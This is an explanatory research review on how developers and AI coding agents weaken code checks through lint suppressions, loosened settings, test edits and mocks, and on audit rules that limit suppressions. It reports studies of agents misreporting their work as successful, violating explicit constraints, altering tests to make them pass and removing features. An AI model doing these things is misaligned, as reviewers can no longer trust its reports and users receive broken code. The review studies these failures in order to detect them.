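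To distinguish quiet weakening from ordinary maintenance, researchers would also have to work out which settings were in force. Updating a preset's version number can change its rules without any edit to the linter's own file. Developers told Tómasdóttir and colleagues that such updates can produce many new warnings, some of which they fix and some of which they override. Command-line options and pipeline files can also change the outcome. Researchers would then need to read a sample of the lost warnings to see how many concerned real problems, and check whether the developer had given a reason for the change.

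No published study appears to have done this for linter or build settings. The closest is *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), which covers rules that search computer logs for signs of an attack. It sorts changes by whether they expand or contract a rule's logic, but this describes the rule's text rather than the events it catches. A longer rule can catch more events if the added condition is joined with "or", or fewer if it is joined with "and". The paper also reports that when the next commit reversed a change, it typically did so within five to seven days, depending on the collection of rules. A study of settings could measure the same interval to help separate temporary loosening, like the one in the Go project, from loosening that lasts.

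*Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) shows that researchers can classify agents' changes on a large scale. They used a language model and manual analysis to look for security weaknesses in 16,112 file changes from 4,022 agent pull requests, and found at least one in 38.9% of the pull requests. They looked for problems such as exposed passwords and unsafe dependencies, so they didn't measure how many edits loosened a check. The same approach could give a first estimate of how many edits to build settings did so. Ghaleb has published the data, and one person could read all 2,383 pull requests that changed a pipeline file in about 200 hours, at five minutes each.

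## Comments that admit a shortcut, and shortcuts nobody reports

A reviewer who finds a suppression comment or a loosened setting has to guess why it is there, unless its author left a note. Programmers call code that saves time now but makes more work later "technical debt". Admitted debt is technical debt that a developer acknowledges in a comment. For example, a developer of the testing tool JMeter wrote "Hack to allow entire URL to be provided in host field".

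An admission informs a reader, while a suppression instructs a tool. One line can do both, as in this version of the exception handler from the tax function:

```python
except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001  # TODO: catch only a missing file
    return 0.0
```

This version only instructs the tool:

```python
except Exception:  # noqa: BLE001
    return 0.0
```

The `# noqa: BLE001` comment suppresses the linter's warning with or without the TODO, so both versions weaken the check equally, and the shop can stop charging tax under either. Disclosing a shortcut therefore doesn't change whether it weakens a check. But the version with the TODO is not quiet weakening, because a reviewer can see what is wrong and object. A TODO without a suppression weakens nothing, since the linter still reports the warning.

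### How much debt developers admit

Potdar and Shihab began this line of research in 2014. According to *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019), they read 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and collected 62 phrases that signal a shortcut, from "fixme" to "hope everything will work". They found comments admitting a shortcut in 2.4% to 31% of files, depending on the project. Later papers sometimes quote only the top of that range. *Characterizing and Mitigating Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), for example, gives the study's finding as 31% of source files.

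Experienced developers wrote most of the comments admitting a shortcut, and these comments were no more common before a release or in more complex changes. This is only weak evidence against the idea that deadlines cause shortcuts, because developers in a hurry may take more shortcuts but document a smaller share of them, so the number of admissions could stay the same.

Searching for fixed phrases is also unreliable. When Bavota and Russo applied the 62 phrases to 159 projects, over 25% of the matches they checked were not admissions. The method also misses many admissions. Xiao and colleagues searched 253,555 comments in build files with an expanded list and found 3,424 admissions. They then read 384 of the comments that the search had not matched, and 13 of these (3.4%) were admissions. At that rate, the roughly 248,500 unmatched comments would contain about 8,400 admissions, more than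 twice as many as the search found. The sample is small, but even at half that rate, the search would have missed more admissions than it found.

### What happens to the comments

Potdar and Shihab found that developers eventually removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of comments admitting a shortcut. The main study of removal, *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017), followed five Java projects and found higher rates, from 40.5% to 90.6%. On average, the person who had added the comment made 54.5% of the removals. The median time to removal was between 18 and 172 days, depending on the project. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) reports that the averages were much longer, at 82 to 613 days, so some comments must have lasted for years. Bavota and Russo found that developers removed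 57% of admissions, after more than 1,000 commits on average.

A comment can disappear without anyone fixing the code. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the data of Maldonado and colleagues to see what had happened. After they deleted duplicates and inconsistent entries, 3,727 admissions remained, of which developers had removed 2,243 (60%). Of the removed comments, 1,983 belonged to a particular method (a function in a class). In 292 of those cases, somebody had only moved or reworded the comment or renamed its file. The other 1,691 divide as follows:

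| What happened to the code | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody deleted the whole class | 500 | 30% |
| Somebody deleted the method | 236 | 14% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| Somebody changed the method | 779 | 46% |

If comments outside methods followed the same pattern, developers removed the comment and changed the code in about a quarter of all cases:

0.60 × (1,691 / 1,983) × 0.46 ≈ 0.24

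This is only a rough measure of how much debt they repaid. Some of the changes may have been unrelated to the shortcut, and some of the deleted classes may have been replaced by better ones. Removing a comment without changing the code can also be reasonable. In the code review tool Gerrit, a developer deleted a comment asking for a better sorting method after deciding that the existing one was fine.

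When developers removed a comment that admitted a shortcut, their commit message mentioned the shortcut, directly or indirectly, only about 8% of the time. Someone reading the project's history would usually see that the comment was gone, but not whether the problem had been fixed.

### Admissions in build files

Build files are more relevant to weakened checks because they often contain the settings for analyzers and tests. Xiao and colleagues studied Maven, a build tool for Java, and read 500 of the 3,424 admissions they had found. Almost half (49%) were in the part of the file that configures plugins, where Maven projects typically set up tools such as SpotBugs. That part also contains 43% of the lines, so admissions are only slightly more common there than its size would suggest.

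Developers blamed limitations in tools or libraries in half of the comments, and the difficulty of managing dependencies in 24%. The most common purpose was to record something to fix later (39%), followed by explaining a workaround (22%). The study doesn't report how many comments concern a loosened check, so it can't show how often developers admit to loosening one.

Some of this debt remains only because nobody has returned to it. The researchers picked 16 cases that looked ready to fix and sent the projects a proposed fix for seven and a report for nine. Developers resolved eight of the 16. Counts also need care because developers who copy a build file may copy its admissions too, so ten identical comments may represent one decision. Xiao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Characterizing Clones of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems*, looked for such duplicates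 among 50,608 admissions from four build tools.

### Admissions about AI code and admissions by agents

*Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?* (2020) notes that the person who writes a comment admitting a shortcut may not be the person who last changed the code. Researchers usually call these shortcuts "self-admitted technical debt", which suggests that people are describing their own, but the 2020 paper notes that the paper that introduced the term never said so. With AI-generated code, the comment may be a person's description of a tool's work.

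Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created*, studied such comments. They searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments that mention an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and found 6,540 after removing duplicates. Of these, 96 also contained "TODO", "FIXME", "HACK" or "XXX". They discarded 15 in which nobody had actually used AI or there was no debt, which left 81:

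| Type of debt | What the developer admits | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The code is badly structured or a temporary workaround | 33 |
| Requirement | The code is unfinished | 17 |
| Test | Somebody still needs to test or verify the code | 17 |
| Defect | The code has a known bug | 11 |
| Documentation | The documentation is missing or may be wrong | 3 |

Test debt makes up 21% of these comments, compared with 2% in an older collection of admissions. This may mean developers often add AI code before testing it. But developers who haven't checked a piece of code may also be most likely to note that an AI wrote it, which would also raise the percentage.

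Developers, not agents, made all 81 admissions about AI code. Developers blamed the AI for a problem in only 22. In another 34, the developer was unsure whether the code was right. One kept a function that Copilot had suggested while admitting, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". In 19, the AI was helping to reduce technical debt, for example by writing tests, and in the last six its role was unclear.

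The 81 comments are about 1.2% of the 6,540, but that percentage doesn't measure how common debt is in AI code. The search would miss a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT, not sure it works" if it had none of the four keywords, and it would miss any code whose developer never mentioned the tool.

Agents sometimes admit their own shortcuts, as people do. Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, analyzed 525 admissions that agents had written in the AIDev pull requests. These were slightly more technically detailed than human admissions, but both kinds often described a problem without explaining how to fix it. The agents mostly wrote about unfinished requirements and design problems, and some of their comments concerned pipelines and dependencies. The study doesn't show how often agents disclose their shortcuts,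 because that would require knowing how many they took.

### What developers catch agents misreporting

Logs of people working with agents show some of the cases where an agent did not report a shortcut. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined public logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded episodes without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

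The most common problem, in 38.33% of the episodes, was that the agent violated an explicit constraint. One agent turned a minimal database change into a full migration. In 22.58%, the agent misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Some agents said that tests or deployments had succeeded when the next turn showed that they had not. In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent also violated a constraint. These roughly 1,000 episodes are the closest to the quiet weakening of checks, because the agent broke a rule and reported that it had followed it. The study does not report how many of the rules concerned checks.

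These percentages are shares of episodes, not of sessions. Misreporting accounts for 22.58% of episodes, or about 3,640. Those episodes occurred in at most 18% of the 20,574 sessions, and in fewer if some sessions had several.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations and misreporting each rose as a share of all problems, but the overall rate of problems per user message fell, so the rising shares don't show that either problem became more frequent. For example, if 1,000 messages once led to 100 episodes, including 20 misreports, and now lead to 50 episodes, including 15 misreports, the share of misreports has risen from 20% to 30% even though their number has fallen. The rise in misreporting was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents in code editors and agents on the command line.

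The largest gap is that the study includes only problems that a developer noticed and mentioned. If an agent silences a warning and reports that all checks pass, and nobody looks further, the study records no episode, so the most successful concealment is missing from the data. The study's design also makes agents look worse in one respect, because it usually excludes problems that an agent corrected before anyone objected. This lowers the share of problems that agents fixed without being asked, which was only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution.

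How much developers miss depends on how they check the code. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code. But one interviewee described checking how the application behaved without fully understanding the code. That check would not reveal a new suppression comment, because the comment doesn't change the program's behavior.

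### Descriptions that do not match the code

An agent can also disclose a shortcut in a pull request description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the descriptions of 23,247 agent pull requests match the code. It scores each pull request on whether the description is a suitable length for the size of the change, mentions types of file that actually changed, and uses wording that fits the kind of task.

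By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and below 1% for the other three agents. These figures are rough, because in a sample the researchers labeled by hand, only about 74% of the descriptions the score flagged were real mismatches, and the score flagged only 55% of all the real mismatches.

The researchers also read 432 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code only partly or not at all. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes the code did not contain. Many of these may have been unfinished work rather than false reports, since the researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In 22.0%, the description left out significant changes, a category that would include unreported weakening of checks. Such omissions made up over half of Cursor's mismatches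 and about two-fifths of Codex's and Devin's.

The score would rarely reveal a small omission. If an agent added `# noqa: BLE001` to the tax function and called the pull request "Fix tax rate loading", the description would be short, like the change, and would fit both the file and the task. The score would probably show no problem, even though the description didn't mention the suppressed warning, which is what a reviewer would most need to know.

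Maintainers accepted badly mismatched pull requests less often than others, but they still merged 115 of the 406 (28.3%), compared with 80.0% of the rest. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the task and the size of the change.

Gong and colleagues have no human pull requests for comparison. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by humans and finds only small differences. Agents' commit messages were slightly more similar to the code (a score of 0.72, against 0.68 for humans), while their pull request descriptions were slightly less similar to the commits they summarized (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* also finds that agents' descriptions generally agree with their changes. These results are good evidence that agents usually describe the main purpose of a change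 correctly. But these measures of overall similarity, like the score Gong and colleagues use, would barely change if a description left out one sentence about a suppressed warning.

### What a low number of admissions means

Wilson (2023), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, counted 18 uses of "FIXME" in a small open-source project and almost the same number in a much larger codebase at work. Wilson suggests this could reflect a fixed tolerance for debt in any project or a lower tolerance at work. The programmers at work might also have taken as many shortcuts but written fewer of them down.

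The number of admissions is the number of shortcuts multiplied by the share that people or agents disclose. Two very different repositories can therefore have the same count:

| Repository | Shortcuts | Share disclosed | Admissions | Undisclosed shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few shortcuts, mostly disclosed | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
| Many shortcuts, mostly undisclosed | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |

A change in the count is just as ambiguous. If a team tells its agents not to leave TODO comments, the number of admissions will fall even if the code stays the same. If the team requires a reason for every suppression, the number may rise because more existing shortcuts become visible.

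Some debt goes unreported because nobody recognizes it. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) finds that agents often write new code for something the project can already do. An agent that never found the existing function could not have disclosed the duplication. Reviewers responded to these pull requests neutrally or positively, so the duplication accumulated unnoticed. If the shared logic has a bug, a developer may fix the original and miss the copy.

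To measure disclosure, researchers need a list of shortcuts that doesn't depend on anyone admitting them. Liu and colleagues partly did this by using analyzers to find debt in AI commits, though their method may miss silenced warnings. For weakened checks, researchers could list every new suppression, type escape and loosened setting in a sample of pull requests, decide which ones weakened a check, and look for a stated reason in the comments, commit messages and descriptions. Comparing agents and people this way would show which group discloses a larger share of its shortcuts, but no published study appears to have done so.

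## Do findings about people carry over to agents?

Researchers have counted how often people suppress warnings, but nobody has published a comparable count for agents. One way to fill the gap is to argue from people to agents:

1. People suppress a warning when a check blocks them and a fix costs more than it seems worth.
2. Agents run into the same checks.
3. Training and instructions push agents to make checks pass.
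4. Reviewers miss small edits.
5. So agents will weaken checks in similar ways, and more often as they write more code.

The four premises are all partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The best comparison of agents and people so far is about tests, and its results differ from what we would expect if the argument were right.

### What a fix costs an agent

Only some human suppressions avoid the work of fixing a real problem. In the Java projects that Liargkovas and colleagues studied, about 31% of suppressions hid a real problem, and most of the rest silenced warnings that were wrong or didn't matter. If an agent had the same habits, most of the suppressions it added would be harmless.

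Agents may also have less reason to suppress warnings, because fixing the problem is cheap for them, whereas a developer might postpone a fix that takes half an hour. In Wynter's experiment, the mid-size model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, produced a working repair in 90% of runs when it received reports that located the problem and a warning if it deleted files. The average cost was 17 cents.

Even when a fix takes little effort, an agent may lack the knowledge to make it. Without reports, each model repaired the defect in at least 14 of 15 runs if it was visible in the code itself, but in only 5 to 19 of 45 runs if the change broke a rule about the project's architecture. A linter helps with such rules because it identifies the rule and the line, but it can't determine which failures the tax function should handle.

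Agents can also take shortcuts that save very little money. The warning about deletions nearly stopped the mid-size model from removing features, yet it raised the average cost of a run only from 14 cents to 17. The costs that developers weigh therefore don't seem to explain why the agent removed features.

### Agents that obey a check too readily

Agents face the same checks as people, at least where those checks block a merge. The premise about training also has some support, since models in experiments such as *ImpossibleBench* (2025) often altered or exploited tests to make them pass. But pressure to satisfy a check can also lead a model to follow a warning it should have rejected, which is the opposite of suppressing it.

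In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran the security analyzer Semgrep while three models wrote Python programs. Whenever Semgrep raised a warning, their system deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the warning and a recommendation to the prompt, and let the model continue. They instructed the model to follow the recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

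One set of tasks required a web server to accept connections from other machines. Semgrep warns about the setting that allows this:

```python
app.run(host="0.0.0.0")    # the task requires this; Semgrep warns
app.run(host="127.0.0.1")  # no warning, but other machines can't connect
```

The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases. A developer who understood the task would probably have kept the setting and added a suppression comment with a reason, which would have been correct. An agent that suppresses fewer warnings than people do is therefore not necessarily doing better work.

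Lunghi and colleagues contrast this "overcompliance" with developers' tendency to ignore false alarms and leave their code intact. The contrast may be smaller in ordinary use. Their system pushed the models toward compliance by deleting flagged code repeatedly, up to five times. The models were small or medium-sized and lacked a coding agent's tools. They also didn't always comply. The strongest of the three kept the flagged behavior in 53% of cases for a rule about requests to web addresses that a program computes as it runs.

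The result still weakens the case for applying findings about people to agents. An agent under pressure to pass a check can suppress it or damage the code to satisfy it, and how often developers suppress warnings doesn't help predict which the agent will do.

Wynter cites research by Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that agents followed the instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, where a team writes down its rules for agents. The files did not generally make agents more successful at their tasks, and they raised costs by over 20%. A rule against unexplained suppressions might therefore work even if it doesn't improve the rest of the code. But the models in the Semgrep experiment mostly failed to follow an instruction to put the task first, and the most common complaint in the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied was that an agent had violated an explicit constraint. Instructions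 have some effect, but a team shouldn't rely on them without checking the results.

### How closely people review agents' changes

The evidence about reviewers is mostly indirect. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compares how core and occasional contributors to a project use agents. Of the 6,819 agent pull requests it examined, all of which maintainers had accepted, 1,501 (22%) had review comments. The lack of comments on the rest doesn't mean they all went unread, since a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. Reviewers' attention also varies by agent. In the review records that *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) analyzes, Copilot's pull requests received 3.6 human reviews on average, while those from Codex and Devin typically received one or two quick ones.

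Merge times also hint that people barely look at agents' changes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the agent pull requests in its Java sample were merged within 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for people's. But the typical repository in the sample had three stars and three contributors, so many of the fast merges may be developers accepting work they had watched an agent do.

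None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice a new suppression comment. Even if reviewers often miss these comments, they would miss them in people's changes too. That would be a reason to expect a difference between agents and people only if reviewers scrutinize agents' changes less.

The claim about growing output is stronger, but it concerns the total number of suppressions, not the rate. In Milanese and colleagues' 16-month sample, 40% of the agent pull requests were merged in the last two months. If agents wrote ten times as much code as people and suppressed warnings half as often per line, they would still add five times as many suppressions. A team that has to review all of them would care about that total despite the lower rate.

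### Tests: a comparison within repositories

A repository's tests are also checks, and deleting a test or removing its conditions can weaken them. If findings about people carry over to agents, agents should often remove tests that stand in their way. Milanese and colleagues provide the best evidence on this, from 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories. They identified 18,375 pull requests with agent involvement from traces such as branch names, account names and co-author lines, and treated the other 95,759 as human work. Every repository had at least ten pull requests of each kind.

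Among pull requests of the same size within the same repository, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher for agents than for humans. Without accounting for size and repository, the rates were nearly equal, with 60.1% of agent pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changing test code.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. For a pull request of 50 changed lines, the researchers' model predicts that agents change tests 56.4% of the time and people 43.8%:

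Agents: 0.564 / 0.436 ≈ 1.294

People: 0.438 / 0.562 ≈ 0.779

Odds ratio: 1.294 / 0.779 ≈ 1.66

The result differs slightly from 1.65 because of rounding. Although the odds ratio is 1.65, agents in this example are about 1.29 times as likely to change tests (56.4 / 43.8), not 1.65 times. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and one below 1 would mean that agents do something less often.

The simple percentages hide the difference because agents and people don't work in the same places. These invented numbers show how that can happen:

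| Pull requests that change tests (invented) | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repository with a strong testing habit | 210 of 300 (70%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Repository with a weak testing habit | 30 of 100 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both repositories together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Agents change tests more often in each repository, but the totals are equal because agents do more of their work in the repository where tests are rare. The real data have the same pattern. Agents changed tests more often than people in 272 of the 391 repositories and less often in 114. The ninefold difference in `any` that Lee and colleagues reported also comes from totals across repositories, so it could shrink or grow in a comparison within repositories.

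The difference between agents and people also varies widely across repositories, so a team can't assume that the average applies to its own code. Milanese and colleagues estimate that 95% of repositories have odds ratios between 0.24 and 11.33, which means that in some projects agents change tests much less often than people do.

### Whether agents weaken tests

The kind of change matters more than the number. Among pull requests that changed tests, agents mostly added new ones and left the old ones alone:

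| What the pull request does | Odds ratio, agents against people | Difference per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a test | 1.50 to 1.58 | 7 to 10 more |
| Modifies an existing test | 0.70 to 0.76 | 5 to 8 fewer |
| Deletes an existing test | 0.51 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 fewer |

The ranges cover three situations: pull requests that change only tests, tests of the code that the pull request changes, and other tests in the same pull request. The gap in deletions was smallest for tests of the changed code, where a deletion is often unavoidable because the code under test is gone.

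This is evidence against the prediction that agents routinely delete the tests that block them, but it isn't decisive because the study includes only merged pull requests. Reviewers may have rejected the worst deletions or asked agents to undo them before the merge.

A smaller study, *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026), has a result that looks worse for agents. It checked whether agents' test changes made the tests run more of the agents' new code. In the Java pull requests where coverage did not increase, excluding those whose new code existing tests already fully covered, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. But the study did not compare agents with people, who also delete tests. Milanese and colleagues cite older research on six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because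 the tested code no longer existed.

An agent can also weaken a test without deleting it:

```java
// Before
assertEquals(119, shop.totalPrice(100));

// After
shop.totalPrice(100);
```

The second version runs the same code but fails only if the code crashes. Researchers say such a test has no oracle, meaning no condition for distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one. Agents removed the oracle from 458 (0.79%) of the existing tests they modified, while people removed it from 1,658 (0.49%) of theirs. But the statistical model's estimate is that, in a typical repository, agents remove oracles far less often than people do.

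Milanese and colleagues do not trust either answer. The losses come from a few projects, and in some of these, agents removed oracles much more often than people did. Some apparent losses may also be harmless, because the researchers counted only conditions inside the test itself, so a condition that a developer moved to a shared function would look like a loss. They conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken the tests they modify more often than people do.

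The study would miss subtler weakening. If an agent changes the expected price from 119 to 100 so that a broken function passes, the test still has an oracle. The researchers would record one condition removed and one added, as they would if a developer had corrected a mistake. They found no difference in how often agents and people removed conditions, but the reasons for removing them may have differed.

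New tests written by agents lacked an oracle less often than those written by people (about 6.4% compared with 10.6%), though part of the gap may come from people's greater use of shared functions.

Agents were less likely than people to modify or delete existing tests, which suggests that they may also leave old suppressions alone unless somebody asks. This weakens the objection that agents could reduce the number of suppressions by cleaning up old ones. However, useless suppressions are easier to remove than tests, because a linter can list the comments that hide nothing, while deleting a test requires judging whether anyone still needs it. Nobody seems to have measured how often agents remove old suppressions.

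### Mocks

A new test can also be less demanding than it looks. A mock is a stand-in for a real part of a program, which a test uses to avoid depending on something slow or unpredictable, such as a payment service. This test replaces the function that reads the shop's tax rate:

```python
@patch("shop.load_tax_rate", return_value=0.19)
def test_total(mock_rate):
    assert total_price(100) == 119
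```

The test checks the arithmetic but never reads the tax file. It would pass even while the shop was charging no tax.

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined 169,361 commits that changed tests in TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. Agents added mocks in 36% of theirs, and other authors in 26%, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.59. The gap was smaller when the researchers compared agents and people in the same repositories:

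| Repositories | Agents | People | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 agent commits (282 repositories) | 27% | 24% | Negligible |
| 50 or more agent commits (179 repositories) | 36% | 28% | Small |

These figures are medians, and Hora and Robbes did not adjust them for commit size. A commit that adds ten tests has more chances to include a mock than a commit that adds one. In Java, Milanese and colleagues compared individual new tests of equal length and found no clear difference in mock creation (odds ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.19). The two studies covered different languages and used different methods, so they don't contradict each other. Agents may use somewhat more mocks in some projects, but the figures of 36% and 26% probably overstate the difference. Many mocks are also good practice, and neither study judged which ones left a real problem untested.

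### How to compare suppressions fairly

A study of suppressions could borrow the best methods from the research on tests. It would use repositories where both agents and people contribute and where a linter or type checker can block a merge. The researchers would compare agents' and people's changes of similar size within the same repository, counting new suppression comments per 1,000 added lines. They would have to exclude comments that were only moved and separately report bulk additions, such as those from Ruff's `--add-noqa` command.

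Counting is not enough, because many suppressions are correct. Two people should therefore read a random sample without knowing who wrote each change, and judge whether the suppression hides a real problem. The results for one repository might look like this:

| Invented example | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Added lines | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| New suppressions | 50 | 120 |
| New suppressions per 1,000 added lines | 1.25 | 2.00 |
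| Justified suppressions | 35 (70%) | 102 (85%) |
| Unjustified suppressions | 15 | 18 |
| Unjustified suppressions per 1,000 added lines | 0.375 | 0.30 |

In this example, agents suppress warnings 1.6 times as often as people, but their rate of unjustified suppressions is 20% lower. They still add more unjustified suppressions in total because they write more code. Agents would look worse than people to someone who saw only the third row, and better to someone who saw only the last.

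The difference between 15 and 18 could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would need many repositories. In the Java study, the median agent change is 93 lines. At about one new suppression per 1,000 lines, a pull request that adds that many lines would contain one roughly 9% of the time, so a few hundred pull requests would yield only a few dozen suppressions to read. The Java dataset is public and has more than 18,000 agent pull requests, so it would be a reasonable place to start.

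Identifying agents is harder, because some leave no trace and their work is counted as human. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) distinguishes disclosed agents from "silent" ones in code that sets up servers and networks. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure in 34.0% of their pull requests and people in 21.4%, but the study found no robust difference between silent agents and people in the kinds of changes they made. The results of a suppression study limited to disclosed agents might therefore not apply to silent ones. Milanese and colleagues warn that it is unclear which way such misclassification would bias their results.

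Suppressions per line also depend on how many warnings each group's code triggers. An agent that writes cleaner code will have less to suppress, even if it suppresses every warning it meets. Researchers could test the premise about blocked changes directly by looking at pull requests that first failed a check and later passed it, and recording whether the author fixed the code, suppressed the warning, deleted the code or changed the settings. They should include pull requests that were never merged, because merged pull requests reflect what reviewers accept as well as what agents do.

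## Rules that find, limit or require reasons for suppressions

A team can restrict suppression without knowing whether agents or people do more of it. A suppression audit is a rule or tool that finds, counts or limits suppressions, or requires a reason for each one. Popular linters and type checkers offer at least five kinds of audit, all clearly documented. But nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether any of them makes developers suppress fewer warnings.

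### Reporting suppressions that hide nothing

Ruff's rule RUF100 looks for useless suppressions, such as the one in the first line here:

```python
import taxes  # noqa: F401

def total(price):
    return price * (1 + taxes.rate())
```

A developer added the comment when nothing in the file used the import. Ruff reports any suppression comment that doesn't match a warning it finds, and it reports this one because `total` now uses the import. It can also delete such comments automatically, according to Ruff's *unused-noqa (RUF100)*.

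ESLint's *Configure Rules* describes a similar setting, `reportUnusedDisableDirectives`. ESLint (2023) let users choose its severity, and as with ESLint's ordinary rules, only "error" can block a merge. Few teams seem to have used the setting before then. The developer who proposed the change searched the top 1,000 ESLint plugins and found only a handful of shared configurations that turned it on.

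In the ten Python projects that Hu and colleagues followed, a report like this could have listed up to 952 comments. It would also have come sooner than the developers' own cleanups, because every useless suppression that developers were seen removing was already useless before the commit that removed it. But the report would have prevented at most 6 of the 59 unintended suppressions. The other 53 were already hiding at least one warning when they began to hide more, so they were never useless. The report also never lists a suppression that hides a real bug, because that suppression is still hiding a warning.

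Checks for unused suppressions also have technical gaps. RUF100 ignores codes that Ruff doesn't recognize, since they may belong to another tool. A bare `# ruff: noqa` comment also switches off RUF100, so Ruff can't report that comment as unused. Ruff's *Fix RUF100 to detect unused file-level noqa directives with specific codes* describes this as the intended behavior and leaves it unchanged. Mypy's equivalent check skips code that Mypy considers unreachable, such as a branch for a different version of Python.

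### Suppressions that expire with the problem

Some suppressions, like the `@ts-expect-error` comments that Pohle's agents wrote, complain when they are no longer needed. TypeScript has had these since 2020:

```typescript
// @ts-expect-error: the library's types leave out the currency
pay(order.total, "EUR");
```

The `pay` function accepts a currency, but the library's type declarations omit it, so TypeScript would normally report an error. The comment suppresses that error. If a later version of the library corrects its types, the error disappears and TypeScript reports the comment as unused. TypeScript would not report the older comment, `@ts-ignore`, which would stay in the file.

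This applies only to individual comments where the developer chose `@ts-expect-error`. Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 3.9* (2020) recommends `@ts-expect-error` for short-term workarounds and for teams that want to remove suppressions promptly. It recommends `@ts-ignore` in larger projects where new errors have no clear owner, and during an upgrade when a line fails in one version of TypeScript but not the other.

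Rust has a similar attribute, `#[expect]`, which names the warning it suppresses. Rust's *UNFULFILLED_LINT_EXPECTATIONS* describes the message the compiler produces if that warning would not have occurred. A Linux kernel patch series on Patchew shows that this message is only a warning by default, so the build still passes unless the team treats warnings as errors.

An expiring suppression can go unreported after the original problem is fixed if the code it covers has another problem. Suppose the library corrects its types, but someone has meanwhile misspelled `order.total` as `order.totl`. The line still contains an error, so TypeScript hides the misspelling and doesn't report the comment as unused. A Rust attribute is narrower because only the kind of warning it names keeps it valid. But if it covers a whole module, one old instance of that warning keeps it valid while it hides new ones.

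The suppression also doesn't expire if nobody fixes the problem, because TypeScript and Rust react to changes in the code, not to the passage of time. Hu and colleagues suggest that tools could show suppressed warnings again after a certain time, so that developers have to reconsider them.

### Bans on suppressions that name no rule

Mypy's optional check `ignore-without-code` rejects a suppression comment that doesn't say which error it is for. This example shows why that matters:

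```python
class Order:
    def __init__(self, note: str) -> None:
        self.note = note

order = Order("gift wrap")
order.ntoe = 42  # type: ignore
```

The developer wanted to store a number in a text field and expected Mypy to report an error, so they added a suppression comment. The comment also hides their misspelling of `note`. With `# type: ignore[assignment]`, Mypy would have suppressed only errors about assigning the wrong type and would have reported the misspelling.

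A developer or agent can easily satisfy the ban without thinking. In a similar example in Mypy's *Error codes for optional checks*, the message about the bare comment suggests `type: ignore[attr-defined]`, the code for the misspelling. Pasting in that suggestion satisfies the rule but still suppresses the error. However, the diff now shows the error code, which gives a reviewer some chance of noticing the bug.

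A ban is also of little use unless it covers the broadest suppressions. A bug report noted that Ruff's ban, rule PGH004, accepted bare comments that silence a whole file. Such a ban would not have prevented the 59 unintended suppressions in the Python projects, because every suppression in that study named a kind of warning.

### Required reasons

The linter plugin typescript-eslint can require a written reason for suppressing a TypeScript error. Its *ban-ts-comment* rule, under the recommended settings, forbids `@ts-ignore` and allows `@ts-expect-error` only with a description of at least three characters. The strict settings raise the minimum to ten, which rules out "TODO" as a description. A team can also require the description to match a pattern, such as an error number followed by "because" and an explanation.

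Rules that require a reason for each suppression catch those that give reviewers no explanation to judge. They can therefore make unexplained suppressions less common, even if developers weaken checks as often as before.

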